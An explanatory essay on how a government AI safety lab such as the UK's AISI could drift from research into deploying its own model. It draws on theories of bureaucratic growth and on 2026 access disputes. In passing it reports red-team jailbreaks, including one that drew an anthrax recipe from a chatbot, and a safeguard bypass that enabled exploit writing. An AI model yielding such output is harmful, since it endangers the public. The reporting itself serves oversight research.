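# How a Government AI Safety Lab Could Drift from Research into Deploying Its Own Model

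## Government AI safety labs and the stages between research and deployment

A government AI safety lab is a publicly funded body whose stated task is to study and reduce the risks of advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in November 2023, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The Indian Express. Most of their work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Private companies build these models, but some people in the field would like a government lab to train one itself, purely for safety research. A model capable enough to be worth studying could also draft letters and write code, so officials in other departments may ask to use it. Deployment means making a model available for people's ordinary work or daily life, rather than for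 study. A research lab could move into deployment by small steps, first inside government and then with the public, even if nobody had planned to run a service.

### What the labs do now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests companies' models, often before release, and does its own research. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weak points, got one chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax after an algorithm sent it thousands of prompts. The team also broke the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. The Indian Express, which describes both exercises, reports that the team passes its findings to the companies so they can fix the gaps. AISI has no regulatory power to make them do so. It also funds outside research. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants under its Alignment Project, which supports work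 on making AI systems behave as people intend. By then the fund had reached £27 million, including partners' contributions.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is a lump sum and can't be added to the annual figure unless the number of years it covers is known.

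Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In the autumn of 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, but most writing about it uses the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, guidelines for industry, and assessments of foreign models.

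CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill to establish the center in law would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, which would leave CAISI with a few dozen people. But Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The AP also found that the center had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research, although NIST has issued guidance on handling incidents in training and evaluation under the center's new name.

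As of November 2026, neither AISI nor CAISI lists training a frontier model or serving one to users among its tasks, and there is no public sign that either does so. CAISI comes closest to providing a service through an agreement, described by NIST, with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. Under the agreement, CAISI supports the evaluation of models at the point of purchase for USAi, a shared AI platform for federal agencies that CAISI does not run. The same claim is less certain for institutes in other countries. Some are networks of existing research bodies, which may train models for their own purposes, and settling the question would require checking each country. No government safety institute is known to have deployed a frontier model that it built, so evidence about what would happen if one did comes mostly by analogy from other kinds of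 laboratory and other state programmes.

### Why some people want a lab to have its own model

Calls for a publicly trained model arise partly because outside testers cannot see enough of the models companies build. Some tests need full access to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Researchers may also want copies from different stages of training to find out when a dangerous skill or a habit of deception first appears. The Indian Express notes that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are made. Supporters of a public model also argue that it would make the lab more independent. Companies grant access by agreement and could narrow it, and a foreign government could cut it off, a fear that became more credible when the United States put export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026. With its own model, the lab could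 publish whatever it chose about it and deliberately break it for an experiment.

A government lab can get better access to companies' models without training its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger American institute, "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would host companies' models on a secure cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. That is far too few for a frontier training run: Meta used 16,000 such chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI's Colossus cluster has 200,000. Much of the memo is about security, because a lab that holds the weights of a leading model becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. It concludes that unless someone builds a secure enough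 cluster, the institute will be unable to host models without an unacceptable risk of theft.

A cluster of that size could still run a model that answers questions from a fair number of officials. Running a trained model to answer requests (inference) takes far less equipment at any one moment than training does, and a lab can serve a model to users on the same kind of machines its researchers use to test it. Once a lab has a model and somewhere to run it, hardware limits alone will probably not prevent the first outside use.

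### Five stages of deployment

The path from laboratory to public service can be divided into five stages, numbered from 0 because the first involves no deployment. No government has adopted this scale, but it makes cases easier to compare when people use the words "pilot", "tool" and "service" loosely.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What uptime and support they can expect | Who answers for errors |
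|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Research only | Researchers, as an object of experiment | None; the lab may alter, damage or delete the model at any time | The lab, for its findings and for the security of the weights |
| 1. Tool for the lab's own staff | Employees, for coding, searching and summarising | Best effort, with help from colleagues | The employee who uses the output, and the head of the lab |
| 2. Pilot in other departments | A limited group of officials for a fixed period | A contact person and working-hours support until the end date | The host department for its decisions, the lab for faults in the model, as their agreement divides it |
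| 3. Supported civil-service service | Officials across government, with no end date | An uptime target, a help desk, security updates and notice of changes | A named service owner, and above that person a minister |
| 4. Public service | Anyone | Continuous operation, accessibility, and a route for complaints | The state, before regulators, courts and the legislature |

At stage 1, the lab can still switch the model off whenever an experiment needs the machines. This inconveniences only its own employees, who know what the lab is for. Stage 2 adds users who have no obligation to the lab and whose managers have planned work around the tool. Their questions and documents also pass through the lab's computers, so the lab takes on duties of confidentiality that it did not have for its experiments.

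Stage 3 differs from stage 2 in having no end date. The change can look trivial because the software and even the users may stay the same. But a pilot that the two sides have renewed for a third time, with a help desk and a few hundred users who have come to depend on it, is in practice a service. Training is a large expense that ends, whereas inference and support cost money for as long as people use the model, and the cost rises with use.

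Stage 4, public launch, is the hardest to reach by accident because it requires a name, a minister's public support, and legal review of what happens if the model gives a citizen wrong advice on benefits. Unplanned growth is more likely in the middle stages, where an exchange of emails between two directors may be enough to move a lab to the next stage.

### Mission creep and the open decision

Mission creep is the gradual growth of an organization's work beyond its original purpose, without a single deliberate decision to change that purpose. It differs from a political decision to change an agency's mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that a law, a minister or a founding document gives it. A government is entitled to decide that a research lab should run a service. That decision may be wrong, and it may harm the research as much as drift would, but legislators and the press have a chance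 to object in time.

A reader can usually distinguish mission creep from an open decision by checking whether a vote, a new statute or a published decision came before the users. Suppose a lab lends its assistant to forty officials in a neighbouring ministry, extends the trial twice, and a year later issues a strategy that refers in passing to "our civil-service platform". This is mission creep, because the strategy came after the users. It would have been an open decision if parliament had first voted money for a civil-service assistant and assigned the job to the lab.

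The decision also has to name the new task. A press notice about one small pilot does not settle whether the lab should serve the whole civil service, and after ten such notices the lab could be doing so without anyone having asked whether it should. If a lab's charter already includes a broad phrase such as "supporting the safe use of AI across government", almost any service falls within it, and the reader has to find out whether the people who approved the wording intended the lab to run a service.

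### How AISI lost its deployment tasks

AISI's own history is a good case for this test because it grew out of a body that was supposed to serve users. In April 2023 the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the British government, published *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). It followed up an earlier call for rapid action to build national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The same month ministers launched a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. They said in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* that the money would build "sovereign" national capabilities to benefit public services, and would go into infrastructure and public-service procurement. They expected the first public-service pilots within six months. Safety was prominent too, largely as a condition for getting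 businesses and the public to adopt the technology. A day later The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) reported that the taskforce would develop foundation models, which was a natural reading of the announcement, though the government had not quite promised it.

The emphasis had moved by 18 June, when ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus for the coming months would be safety research ahead of the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain would host that autumn. The announcement still mentioned national capability and better public services, so at that point only the taskforce's priorities had narrowed.

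The change became formal in November 2023, when the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the research and model testing, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept two other core tasks, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained the change in a letter to a House of Lords committee on 2 November and promised a document on the institute's functions and scope that same day (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The UK government presented that document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament as a command paper. By the test above, the government plainly made the decision openly.

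Mandates can shrink, as the taskforce's did in little more than six months. Circumstances favoured the change, because a summit was coming, the prime minister took a personal interest in safety, and the taskforce was too new to have many users who would have missed it. The public-sector work could also be moved elsewhere, which may matter most for a lab under pressure to deploy, because ministers who wanted AI in public services could still pursue it while the institute concentrated on research.

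Later changes to both institutes were also mostly public. Peter Kyle, who succeeded Donelan after a change of government, announced AISI's present name at a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a Commons committee that the name reflected a focus on risks with security implications. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced CAISI's new name and mission that June. A later arrangement is less clear. In November 2026, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials who said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This concerns who directs the center and adds no users, but it is the sort of change that happens without a published decision.

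In 2026 the government moved responsibility for AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside a new AI Taskforce. Public Sector Executive describes the effective deployment of AI in the public sector as a key responsibility of the taskforce. Deployment is still a different body's job, as it has been since 2023, but that body now works from the centre of government.

### Plans that include users from the start

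Some proposals include deployment from the start, so the question of drift hardly arises. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, allied democracies and leading companies would jointly fund very large computing clusters and train frontier models together. He compares private, national and allied projects "to develop and deploy" advanced AI, and ranks the allied one first for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse but last for feasibility. One incentive for joining would be access to chips for training and for large-scale inference, which mostly serves users. His closest model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, where a partner's tier affects its place in the queue for access.

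Belfield does attach a condition, defining a safe project as one that deploys nothing until rigorous tests have shown the system to be safe and aligned. He also mentions a "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European particle physics laboratory, as a possible alternative, but favours a project that trains frontier models on the way to human-level AI. If governments signed an agreement like the one he proposes, the founding document would provide for deployment, and critics would have to argue against the plan itself. By contrast, a lab whose founders promised only research moves further from what they approved with each new group of users.

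## Why public agencies enlarge their mandates

Economists and political scientists have debated since the 1960s whether officials want their agencies to grow. If they do, a safety lab that owns a model has a reason to offer it to other departments, because more users would justify more staff and a larger budget. But some scholars think senior officials often dislike running services. If so, most of the pressure to deploy would have to come from outside the lab. These theories predate AI safety labs, and their evidence comes mostly from ordinary departments and local governments, so applying them to a lab requires inference.

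### The budget-maximising bureau

The best-known account of agency growth comes from the American economist William Niskanen. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he listed what officials might want from their jobs, including salary, power, public reputation and an office that is easy to manage, and argued that all of these rise with the agency's total budget. He thought a larger budget was a fair stand-in even for the aims of officials who mainly want to change things for the public good. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he made exceptions for ease of management and ease of making changes, according to Cornejo Rallo (2021), in *Controlando al “burócrata maximizador del presupuesto”*. The exceptions matter here because a help desk would make a small research lab harder to manage.

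In the model, a bureau trades its whole output for a lump sum from a sponsor, usually a legislature. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) sets out the equations from the 1971 book. The sponsor values a quantity of output Q at aQ − bQ², so each further unit is worth less than the one before. Producing it costs cQ + dQ², so each further unit costs more. The efficient output, where value exceeds cost by the most, is Q = (a − c)/[2(b + d)].

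The head of the bureau wants the largest budget that the sponsor will pay. The amount the sponsor will pay peaks at an output of Q = a/2b, so the bureau has no reason to produce more than that. It may have to produce less, because its budget must cover its costs, and above Q = (a − c)/(b + d) the costs exceed what the sponsor will pay. The bureau therefore produces the smaller of these two quantities.

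Suppose a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1. The efficient output is 60/4 = 15. The bureau picks the smaller of 60/2 = 30 and 100/2 = 50, so it produces 30, twice the efficient amount. The first two rows below show the effect on the sponsor, and the other two change the assumptions.

| Case | Output | Value to the sponsor | Lowest possible cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient output | 15 | 1,275 | 825 | 450 |
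| Bureau's choice | 30 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Bureau's choice, higher demand (a = 120) | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Bureau's choice, lower costs (c = 10, d = 0.5) | 50 | 2,500 | 1,750 | 750 |

The 30th unit is worth about 40 to the sponsor and costs about 100. The sponsor agrees to buy it only because the bureau alone knows the true costs. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, thinks the theory contains a fundamental mistake, but he explains clearly how the bureau gets the sponsor to agree, which is by exaggerating the cost of any smaller output. In the example, it would have to convince the sponsor that 15 units cost nearly 1,275 instead of 825, so that buying fewer would seem to save almost nothing.

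### What the lab would be producing

For a safety lab without a model, Q might be the number of evaluations, security tests or research reports it completes in a year. Once the lab has a model that officials can use, Q could also include the number of users or questions answered. However, the equations don't cover changes in the kind of output. They predict that a lab that does evaluations will do too many, so a move into answering civil servants' questions needs another explanation.

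Promotion may be part of the explanation. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time raising demand for their bureau's output, for instance by citing a public "need", with help from the suppliers who would profit. For a lab with its own model, the suppliers would include chip makers and data-centre operators. If a demonstration of an assistant convinces ministers that the lab's work is worth more to them, *a* rises. In the third row of the table, raising *a* by a fifth increases the budget by about half. Ministers can also count an assistant's users, but they may struggle to judge a paper on deceptive AI models. Economists have a separate model of how effort moves towards the tasks that are easiest to measure.

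The last row describes a service that is cheap to run. The bureau stops at 50 units, where the sponsor's valuation peaks, and has 750 left over. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials' real aim is this surplus, because they gain nothing personally from a budget spent entirely on output. Niskanen later named their article among the criticisms that most influenced his views. Cornejo Rallo gives drivers, travel and unnecessary staff as typical uses of the money. In a safety lab, research may be the more tempting use. A director with no interest in running an assistant might still accept one if the surplus paid for experiments the treasury had refused to fund.

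Miller and Moe objected that the sponsor in this theory is too passive. The sponsor tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of output and lets the bureau choose, but in practice legislatures make the final decision. Niskanen defended this assumption by arguing that the committees overseeing an agency tend to want more of its services than the whole legislature does, and can offer their colleagues a yes-or-no vote on a large budget. Miller and Moe doubted this because studies had found congressional appropriations committees to be frugal.

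The result also depends on what happens if the sponsor refuses the bureau's offer, a point that Cornejo Rallo traces to Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's work in 1978. Niskanen had assumed that the sponsor would then get nothing, but last year's budget is usually a more realistic fallback. With the first set of numbers, a sponsor that already buys 15 units for 825 would reject every larger offer, since none would leave it as well off. If it had been buying 10 units at cost, the bureau could get it to buy at most 20. British ministers could likewise turn down a proposed service and keep paying for AISI's research.

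Competition weakens the bureau further. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, shows that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can extract the full value of each unit from its sponsor, and that rivals bring its output closer to what a competitive market would supply. A government lab has few rivals in testing dangerous models before release but would have many in office assistants, which companies sell at prices a treasury can look up. By this logic, the lab should find it easier to oversell its research than to oversell an assistant, unless ministers require officials to use only a state-built model.

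### Territory, new goals and reputation

The economist Anthony Downs sorted officials into five types by motive in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), a summary of the argument he later published in full as *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Climbers want power, income and prestige, and conservers want security and a quiet life. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, advocates to their organization, and statesmen to society as a whole. Conybeare reports Downs's view that climbers dominate a bureau in its early years, which would make empire-building most likely when a lab is young.

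A safety lab probably also attracts many zealots, in Downs's sense. Someone who joined to study how models deceive their users has little reason to want a help desk, but might accept one to protect the research budget. The mix of staff could therefore matter as much as the lab's age, and that mix may change if the lab starts hiring product managers.

Downs also expected each bureau to defend and expand a "territory" of policy. The borders between territories are unclear because bureaus depend on one another's decisions, and officials may fight over these borders just to protect their work from disruption. A lab that lends its model to a ministry enters the territory of whoever runs government technology. In Britain this would now include the AI Taskforce. If Downs is right, Taskforce officials would resist a competing service from AISI, and their resistance could restrain the lab more effectively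 than its charter does.

One of his "laws", which applies to pilots, is that requests for a free service always rise until they exhaust the capacity of the agency that provides it. The agency then rations the service through what he called quasi-prices, such as long delays, lengthy forms or favours in return. If forty officials get free use of a lab's assistant, their colleagues will probably ask for it too. The lab can put them on a waiting list, which may keep the assistant at the pilot stage for some time, or ask for more machines, which moves it towards a supported service. Either can happen without anyone at the lab having set out to expand it.

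Downs thought that bureaus widen their functions as they age, while their officials come to care more about preserving the organization than about doing its job well. In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills studied a sharper version of the problem at the American charity behind the March of Dimes. The charity had raised money to fight polio and had helped to pay for the Salk vaccine, which was proving successful by the time the book came out. It still had a national staff, local chapters and experienced volunteers. Sills expected it to look for another purpose, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects, a change sociologists call goal succession.

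AI safety is unlikely to be solved as clearly as polio was by the vaccine. A lab could more easily lose its purpose because a new government cared less about safety or because companies stopped giving it access to their models. It would still have its own model and people who knew how to run it, and letting officials use the model would be an obvious way to keep both. A public lab also needs a mandate to take on a new purpose, while a charity needs only its donors' agreement. Britain's atomic laboratory at Harwell and the American weapons laboratories, which took on outside customers, are closer comparisons in that respect.

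The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives reputation a larger role. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he argues that some American agencies gained new powers between 1862 and 1928 because their officials were known for competence and had the support of several different groups, which made it politically risky to refuse them. The Post Office is one of his main cases. Congress funded a trial of rural mail delivery in 1893, but the postmaster general declined to run it. A successor began the trial in 1896, farmers petitioned for more routes, and the service became permanent in 1902. The Post Office later offered savings accounts and parcel delivery.

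The history of rural delivery resembles the path from pilot to supported service, including the initial reluctance. A safety lab's reputation might not carry it as far, because that reputation is for skilled and impartial testing. If the lab ran its own assistant, companies could say that it was judging their products while offering one itself, and officials would see each of the assistant's mistakes. On Carpenter's account, a lab would more naturally expand into work that its existing reputation supports. For example, CAISI helps evaluate the models that federal agencies buy, which doesn't require it to have its own model.

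### Reasons to refuse a new task

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than money. By autonomy he meant a distinct task that few rivals share and few outsiders can interfere with. Agency heads may turn down work that would bring them hostile constituencies or that clashes with their employees' sense of mission. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades, resisted taking on drug enforcement even though it would have brought him more staff, partly because he feared that bribes would corrupt his agents.

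Running an assistant for civil servants would reduce a safety lab's autonomy in this sense. Its researchers could no longer shut down the model for an experiment without warning people in other ministries. Privacy officials and departmental technology teams would gain a say in how the lab ran its machines, and companies selling rival assistants would have a reason to lobby against it. Wilson also observed that work outside an organization's culture gets less energy and attention than its core task. If ministers forced an unwilling lab to run a service, the lab might neglect the software rather than openly refuse.

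But the desire for autonomy can also lead an agency to expand. The executives Wilson describes also fight organizations that try to take over their tasks. A lab that would normally refuse to serve users might offer them its model if ministers were about to create a national AI body that would compete with it for engineers and computing time.

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, agreed with Niskanen that officials follow their own interests but disagreed about what those interests are. His 1985 article *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* set out to rebuild the economic models that Downs and Niskanen had made influential, and he developed the argument in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). In his account, much of a larger budget goes to junior staff, contractors or grants, while senior officials have to fight for it and take the blame if the money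 is wasted. Each senior official also gains too little from general growth to campaign for it alone.

According to Dunleavy, senior officials prefer interesting work in a small, elite unit close to political power, so they reshape their agencies, keeping policy advice for themselves and passing routine services to other bodies or contractors. He called this bureau-shaping. His theory fits the British government's Next Steps reforms, which from 1988 moved many services out of ministries into separate executive agencies.

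Under Dunleavy's theory, a safety lab's leaders would have little reason to want an assistant with a help desk. They would prefer to test unreleased models and brief the prime minister, and would try to pass a popular pilot to another department. The division of tasks between AISI and its parent department in 2023 seems to fit this pattern, but it is weak evidence for the theory because ministers had their own reasons for wanting it.

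Dunleavy had in mind senior civil servants, who usually found running a service dull, but an engineer at the lab may find a model with thousands of users more interesting than one that only colleagues see. Engineers who want interesting work could therefore support the first deployment, then turn against it two years later, once most of the work consisted of security updates and complaints.

### Tests of the budget theory

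Researchers have tested Niskanen's theory more often than the others, and the evidence for it is weak. Conybeare found little support for it in the early studies. A 1981 survey he cites collected 19 estimates of how strongly demand for public services responds to price. Only six were high enough to fit a budget-maximising bureau, and in the other cases the bureau could have obtained more money by producing less. Most of the studies concerned local governments, whose sponsors may know more about what they are buying than a national legislature does. A treasury would probably find a frontier AI lab much harder to judge than a town council finds its library, so the theory's failure at local level is only partly reassuring.

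Some evidence is more favourable. In his own 1975 test, also reported by Conybeare, Niskanen found that merged bureaus sometimes received larger budgets than they would have separately. Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites an estimate that rising public demand explained only about half of the public sector's growth. Officials may have caused some of the rest, but so may interest groups and politicians.

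Kiewiet's study is a chapter in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), the main collection of work on the question, edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion. Other chapters examine how officials vote, how they behave under conservative governments and whether the theory applies outside the United States. Blais and Dion concluded that officials regularly ask for larger budgets, but that the evidence that they push for the largest budget possible, or have the power to get it, was much weaker. Niskanen (1996) later called the general theory in his own book clearly incomplete.

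Most later work has cast further doubt on his theory. Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) compared the views of senior American officials with those of the public and found that the officials generally wanted less spending, even in their own departments' fields. Government Executive (2002) reports that 47 percent of the public wanted more money for Social Security, the state pension system, against fewer than 10 percent of the officials. The officials were keener than the public to increase spending on only two of the survey's 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. These are opinions about national programmes, however, and an official who wants a smaller state can still ask for more staff in their own office. Burke's *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (2006) concludes that most tests since 1971 have found the theory to be of limited validity.

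Nearly all of this research concerns money, which is an imperfect guide to whether an agency has taken on new functions. A lab can double its budget to run more safety tests and stay within its mandate, or start deploying its own model on a flat budget by transferring three engineers and a few racks of chips. Refusals are also harder to study than expansions, because an agency that quietly turns down a task may leave no record except a few emails.

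### Who asks first

Several of these theories could explain why a lab came to run the same service, so the most useful evidence dates from before the service began. Budget bids, minutes and letters between departments may show whether the lab, its minister or its future users first proposed letting people outside the lab use the model.

If the lab was the first to propose deploying its model, that would favour Niskanen's theory, especially if it also asked for permanent funding while its research was already well funded. Sills's account would fit better if the lab had just lost its access to companies' models or the interest of its minister. On Carpenter's account, the lab would have gathered outside support before making the proposal. The form of payment is further evidence, because in Niskanen's theory a bureau's power comes from receiving a lump sum. A lab seeking growth should therefore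 prefer a central grant to per-user fees from departments, which could leave one at a time.

When a minister asks for a service before the lab proposes one, the lab's reply matters most. Wilson and Dunleavy would expect the head of the lab to hesitate, set conditions or suggest another host. An enthusiastic reply that asked for a larger service than the minister had proposed would be evidence against both their theories. British ministers asked first when they launched AISI's predecessor, so even a reluctant lab may have to respond to such a request from the start.

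If users ask for the assistant before the lab offers it, and requests multiply once a few of them have free access, Downs's law of free services explains the growth better than ambition inside the lab does. A modest charge would help test this, because much of the demand should disappear if officials were asking for the assistant mainly because it was free.

The first requests for the lab's model can mislead, because a director who wants users may encourage a friendly minister to make them. It is harder to stage a later offer from another department to take over a successful pilot, along with its staff and budget. Faced with such an offer, Niskanen's director would try to keep the pilot, Dunleavy's would gladly let it go, and Wilson's would first want to know who would control the machines.

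## Sovereign-AI ambitions and the loss of access to foreign models

Sovereign AI is AI that a state can use and control without the permission of a foreign company or government. A government that wants it could put pressure on its safety lab to deploy a model. If the government loses access to foreign models, or fears that it will, ministers might ask for a domestic model to fall back on. If the safety lab already has publicly funded computers, engineers and a trained model, offering that model to other departments would look cheaper and quicker than starting a new project.

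Events in Britain in 2026 are good evidence of the loss of access to foreign models and the search for a fallback. But AISI has no frontier model of its own, and there is no public sign that ministers have considered asking it for one.

### The June restriction

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its newest models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working legally in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

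*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how users lost access to the models and partly regained it. The reported trigger for the restrictions was a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which let users find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Firms that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access simultaneously, some in the middle of a task. Government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised of the two models. International users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

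The main interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it gave governments a new kind of risk to plan for. Export controls on AI had previously dealt with chip shipments and transfers of model weights. Legal commentators whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite thought this was the first time a government had enforced them against access to a running model. A customer can insure against a supplier's technical failure or sign up a second supplier, but the supplier can't restore access that the law requires it to withdraw. The department had published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

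Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no assurance about GPS was ever fully credible. If governments think about AI in the same way, restoring access won't end their search for an alternative. The comparison has limits, since a satellite system can serve extra users without extra resources, while every extra user of an AI model needs computing time and the model becomes outdated within a year or two.

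### Losing access as a tester

In September, the question of access extended from using models to testing them. AISI published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports that month claimed the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

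Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that he was very confident it could continue. But he did not name all the models, as The Indian Express notes, so it is unclear from his statement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He also said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

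A ministry that loses its AI assistant can get by with a weaker one, but AISI can't find out whether Mythos 5.1 would help an attacker by testing a British model instead. AISI could still use a British model for research on training, so the September dispute strengthens the case for a research model, but it adds almost nothing to the case for letting civil servants use that model.

The two cases tend to merge in political debate. *Locked in*, from the think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research, cites both the June restriction and the reported request about AISI as reasons why digital sovereignty has become urgent. If ministers approved a research model partly on sovereignty grounds, they would have reason to see it as a national asset from the start. Losing testing access for a long time could also push AISI towards the goal succession that Sills described.

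### The search for a British model

The government's interest in sovereign AI is older than the June restriction. On 16 April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched a £500 million programme to back British AI companies. She told the audience that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" and named AISI among the country's strengths (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). Two months later, the American order gave her argument a concrete example.

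In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies for access ...". Researchers had briefed parliamentarians the day before, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026). They estimated that Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest of Britain's capacity through their own control software, and could make servers in Britain unusable.

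The researchers wanted the state to control enough computing power for critical national functions. They also proposed that Britain develop advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on collaborations such as CERN and Airbus. Those two organisations have different purposes, since CERN runs experiments for physicists and Airbus sells aircraft.

The Council for Science and Technology, an independent body that advises the government, went further towards a public model. In a letter to Narayan, it warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology. It recommended a single government lead for AI sovereignty, trials of AI in national security, health and education, and continued access to the best foreign systems. It also advised Britain to develop some capabilities of its own and explore a publicly governed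 model for researchers, startups and public services, the Cyprus Mail reports.

EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reports that the Council sent the letter in July, though it became public on 19 October. July was after the American order but before the September reports about AISI's access, so the dispute over testing can't have prompted the idea.

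Of the British proposals, this one comes closest to the route from research to deployment, because its intended users include both researchers and public services. But the Council only asked the government to explore the idea, and a "publicly governed" model could come from a university consortium or a company under public oversight as easily as from a government lab. If ministers publicly gave the job to AISI and included public services among the users, they would be openly changing its mandate. Mission creep would be more likely if they funded a research model first and put off deciding whether public services would use it.

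Another research body, the Alan Turing Institute, which is Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a roadmap in November 2026 for a medium-sized open-weight model, with a first build planned for late 2027. Its head, George Williamson, had already argued that Britain should not rely solely on systems that it cannot verify and others may switch off. He thought the country was unlikely to match the largest laboratories' funding but could build smaller models that it owned and startups could use, according to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

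The Turing could build an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and leave a department or company to host it. This would meet much of the demand for a sovereign model while keeping the Turing at the research stage. Keeping building separate from hosting may be hard, though, because the people who trained a model know its faults best, and a department with a broken assistant would probably call them first.

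### What AISI already has

In its *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) guaranteed computing time to both AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, the team behind the programme that Kendall later launched. The time comes from the AI Research Resource, a group of public AI computers that the government plans to expand twentyfold by 2030. AISI is to use its share to evaluate models, attack their safeguards and analyse risks, while the Sovereign AI Unit passes its share to companies and projects it sponsors.

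Keeping the two shares separate protects AISI from losing its machines to startups. Each body divides its own share according to its needs and objectives, so a director could probably move some capacity from experiments to a small internal assistant without a new allocation. A service for the whole civil service would be much harder to justify under the stated purposes. However, the roadmap is a policy paper, so ministers can revise it without a new law. The roadmap also provides for using the public computers quickly in a crisis, including a security emergency, and a sudden loss of foreign models might qualify.

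AISI's staff would be useful for a fallback too. Woodward and Rogoyski list the capabilities that a state without frontier developers can realistically afford. They group independent testing of models with the skills to operate and adapt them, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars a year. The grouping makes sense because testers have to know how to run a model before they can attack it. AISI would therefore be an obvious place for an official to look for people to run a sovereign model.

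The lab is also closer to its potential users than it was. In July 2026 Narayan became leader of the AI Taskforce, which now sits alongside AISI in the prime minister's office. As minister, he also received the Council's letter, and in October he answered the questions about AISI's access. The same person therefore hears the arguments for a British model, for more AI in public services and for a better-equipped safety lab.

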